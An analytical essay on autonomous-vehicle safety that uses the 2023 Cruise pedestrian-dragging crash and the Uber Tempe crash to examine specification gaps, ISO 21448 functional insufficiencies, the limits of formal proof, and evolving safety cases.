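On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and a front wheel ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. In the combined timeline, the car stopped, began to move again about a twentieth of a second later, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

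The second movement was by design. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled over out of traffic or stayed where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact and began to pull over.

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent attributed the decision to three errors. The car misjudged the woman's location, its own location, and which part of the car had hit her. All three are failures of perception or positioning, and Cruise's recall report treats staying put as the right response, so this was a detection failure on the rough test above.

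I think that answer lets the specification off too lightly. The car's own body blocked the lidar's view of the area close to it, so "stay put if someone is under the car" was a rule that it could not reliably follow. Jackson and Zave's first rule, that a specification may mention only what the machine shares with its environment, would have led the engineers to look for signals the car did have. It had tracked a pedestrian a few metres away, its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her, it had lost track of her, and then it had registered an impact. A rule based on those signals might be

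□ ( (impact ∧ missing_ped) → (¬move until cleared) )

Here "missing_ped" means that the car recently tracked a pedestrian nearby and can no longer account for that person, and "cleared" means that a remote operator has checked the scene. The rule keeps the car still even if the software misjudges the point of impact. The usual "until" also requires the clearance to arrive eventually, which the car cannot ensure, so a version without that requirement would be better. Koopman likewise argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving.

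Under such a rule, a car would wait for clearance even after a minor bump, adding to the trouble Cruise cars had already caused in San Francisco by blocking traffic and emergency vehicles. Pulling over was supposed to achieve what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, and that nobody has to show that the risk is minimal.

Another omitted case appears earlier in the crash. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise software had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. It did not use these predictions because it did not account for collisions between other road users.

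The car had also sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was in its lane on the crossing, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this a potential violation of California law, which requires drivers approaching such a pedestrian to reduce speed "or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety. An engineer who formalised this requirement as "never accelerate" would be choosing one possible reading.

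Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. At the higher rate, random simulated driving would need about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of producing one. A fleet on the road would have one sooner. If each of the 950 units in the recall had driven 100 miles a day (an invented figure), the collision would have recurred every three and a half months to three years.

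A directed search for collisions could also have missed the dragging, because it finds its counterexample at the moment of impact and can stop there. CARLA, as described earlier, gave repeatable results only up to the first collision. To find this gap, engineers would have had to start each run with the impact and vary where the person ended up. They would not have needed to anticipate the Nissan's involvement. Someone ending up under a car is a much less far-fetched scenario than tracking a pedestrian through this particular impact, which Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical".

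| Failure | Kind | Design-time search that could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: woman labelled vehicle, bicycle or other | detection failure | images of people pushing bicycles at night |
| Tempe: no expectation that people cross away from crossings | specification gap | crossings at random points, with the real detector |
| Tempe: gentle braking when a collision is unavoidable | specification gap | a search that scores impact speed |
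| San Francisco: lost pedestrian, misjudged impact | detection failure | simulated impacts close to the car, with blocked sensors |
| San Francisco: no allowance for collisions between others | specification gap | crashes in neighbouring lanes |
| San Francisco: movement without a check for a trapped person | specification gap | runs that begin at the impact |

### Insufficiency of specification in ISO 21448

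Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, so a safety analysis limited to malfunctions would have found nothing to correct. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, calls this kind of problem a "functional insufficiency" and distinguishes two types. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the technology, such as a detector that loses a pedestrian after an impact. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs, or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

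The standard's definition of an insufficient specification is narrower than "specification gap" because it covers only gaps that contribute to a hazard. For example, a contract that rejects a safe detector has a specification gap but may not meet the standard's definition.

The standard also sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
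|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car stops for someone at a marked crossing. | The detector takes a pedestrian for a statue, once testers have seen this happen. |
| **Unknown** | An unfamiliar costume that the detector happens to handle well | Someone trapped under the car after an impact that it takes for a side impact |

Developers should use analysis and testing to find unknown hazardous scenarios. They then change the design or restrict the operational design domain until the remaining risk is acceptable. They cannot list the scenarios that remain unknown, so they have to estimate the risk from them statistically, for instance from how often random driving still produces unexpected scenarios.

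The classes do not specify who has to know about a scenario. Uber's operators knew that people crossed roads away from pedestrian crossings, but the prediction rules did not account for them. Under the standard, that scenario was surely known, and the failure was that the operators' knowledge did not make it into the requirements.

### From the road back to the requirements

ISO 21448 extends this work beyond the car's release. The manufacturer has to plan how it will monitor cars in the field, assess whether new observations change the risk, and act if they do. When an observation reveals an insufficiency of specification, the manufacturer returns to the requirements, then to the design and the tests.

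Cruise went through much of this cycle after the crash. It spent about three weeks searching historical driving data and running simulations to find out when the error could recur, then paused driverless operation and updated the software. It told regulators that with the update, the car would have stayed still. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records the end of the federal investigation and accepts the recall as addressing the defect. By then Cruise had stopped operating, so no further driving will test the update.

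The investigation also shows how much field data crash statistics can leave out. NHTSA reviewed 2,759 reports from Cruise about how its cars avoided pedestrians and behaved after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and the car hit the pedestrian in only five of those conflicts. Engineers who revised requirements only after collisions would have five cases to learn from. The other 1,108 conflicts could help identify which rules left too little room, although someone would have to judge each one without complete ground truth.

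A car's logs may also contain the mistake under investigation. Cruise's software wrongly recorded a side impact, so a search of the logs for frontal collisions with pedestrians could have missed the case. The remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but according to Koopman, Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Field feedback depends on people like these contractors having a quick way to report what they see.

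Turning reports into tests may become partly automatic. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes an existing system called SAFE, in which AI models read accident reports and road sketches and extract the participants, their movements and the conditions in a structured form. SAFE uses this to build simulated scenarios that reproduce or vary the crash. But if a report leaves out what happened after the impact, the scenarios will leave it out too.

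### Why no proof can close the gap

Feedback repairs gaps only after they have appeared, sometimes after someone has been injured. Proving before deployment that a contract has no gaps would be much better, but there is a general argument that this is impossible.

1. A proof relates formal texts to each other. It can show that a model of the system satisfies a formula, or that E and S imply R.
2. Safety concerns what happens in the world, for example whether a car drags someone along the road.
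3. A formal text describes the world adequately only if its symbols match the right things and it omits nothing that matters. Whether they do is an informal judgement about the world, and the text cannot settle it.
4. Therefore no proof can show that a contract is adequate for safety.

Formalising the judgement in the third step as well would still leave a judgement for someone to make. An engineer could write a detailed model of streets and pedestrians and prove that the contract is adequate in that model, but the model is another formal text, and someone has to judge whether it matches real streets.

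The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). One of his examples is a false alarm from October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. Smith attributes the error to programs' reliance on models of the world, all of which leave most of it out. A proof that the warning program met its specification would not have revealed the omission if the specification also left out the moon.

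In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer, also a philosopher, attacked a different link, the one between a program and the machine that runs it. He distinguished the program as a text, about which people can prove theorems, from the physical machine. Claims about the machine need evidence from observation, because chips overheat and lenses get dirty. So even a perfect contract and a flawless proof guarantee the car's behaviour only if the hardware works as described. Fetzer's article drew angry letters from researchers in program verification.

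The argument seems to me correct, but it shows only that confidence in a contract has to come partly from evidence other than proof. Contracts can still be adequate and proofs useful. By the same reasoning, no proof can show that a bridge will stand, yet engineers calculate the loads on bridges with good results.

Engineers can test the informal judgement. If E includes the assumption that the road allows braking at 5 m/s², they can brake on that road and measure the deceleration. This works for assumptions they have written down, but not for events nobody has thought of, such as a moonrise.

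A proof can also narrow what people have to judge. Replacing "pedestrian" with "obstacle" removes the hard question of what counts as a pedestrian. Deriving R from E and S replaces the question of whether the car is safe with smaller questions about each assumption. For the Uber car, one of these would have been whether the operator was watching the road. The company could have checked using the camera pointed at her, but the NTSB found that it rarely reviewed what its operators did.

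Developers can at least be explicit about any gaps that remain. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, for a British defence laboratory. A manufacturer that wants to claim its car is safe after a collision usually claims instead that the car meets a set of requirements, which testers can check. The template allows this substitution only with a "side claim" that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

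Reviewers then look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. In the Cruise case, the side claim would be that the rules for pulling over and staying put cover every kind of collision. One rebutting defeater is that a person could be under the car, where the lidar cannot detect them. An undercutting defeater is that every test of the rules ended at the impact.

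Writing the side claim down does not make it true, and the method relies on someone thinking of the right defeater. But a reviewer can challenge a written claim of completeness by asking what the engineers left out. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often omit side claims when they outline a safety case, although a real safety case needs them.

### A specification that changes with the evidence

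A safety argument that was sound at release can become unsound when the streets, the software or the drivers change. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, concludes that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all", and that a safety argument should ideally adapt as its context changes.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a "living assurance specification", a machine-readable collection of contracts, assumptions and safety properties. Each requirement would link to the regulation or hazard it came from, the tests that exercise it, the proofs that depend on it and the monitors that check it on the road.

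Evidence from the field would then strengthen, weaken or invalidate particular claims. Suppose a camera supplier changes its lenses. The car may still be safe, but the tests that set the detector's confidence threshold used the old lenses. The links would therefore mark that threshold for new tests. If the updated detector still satisfied its contract with the rest of the car, engineers would not have to repeat the work on the brakes.

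The researchers also recognise that the links alone are not enough. If a perception component omits a pedestrian from its description of the scene, the planning software can reason correctly from that description and still plan as if the pedestrian were not there. The researchers therefore want components to pass on how certain each item in a description is, where it came from and when it is valid. This information would have been useful in the Cruise car, whose software chose its response from a mistaken description of the impact.

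The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no trial of a living specification on a real vehicle, so there is no evidence yet that one would have caught the problem behind either crash. It leaves open how a specification should change when deployment reveals unknown conditions, and what rules should determine when new evidence overturns an old claim. For example, one operator's report of a person crossing in the wrong place might be enough to reopen a requirement, or a hundred such reports might be needed.
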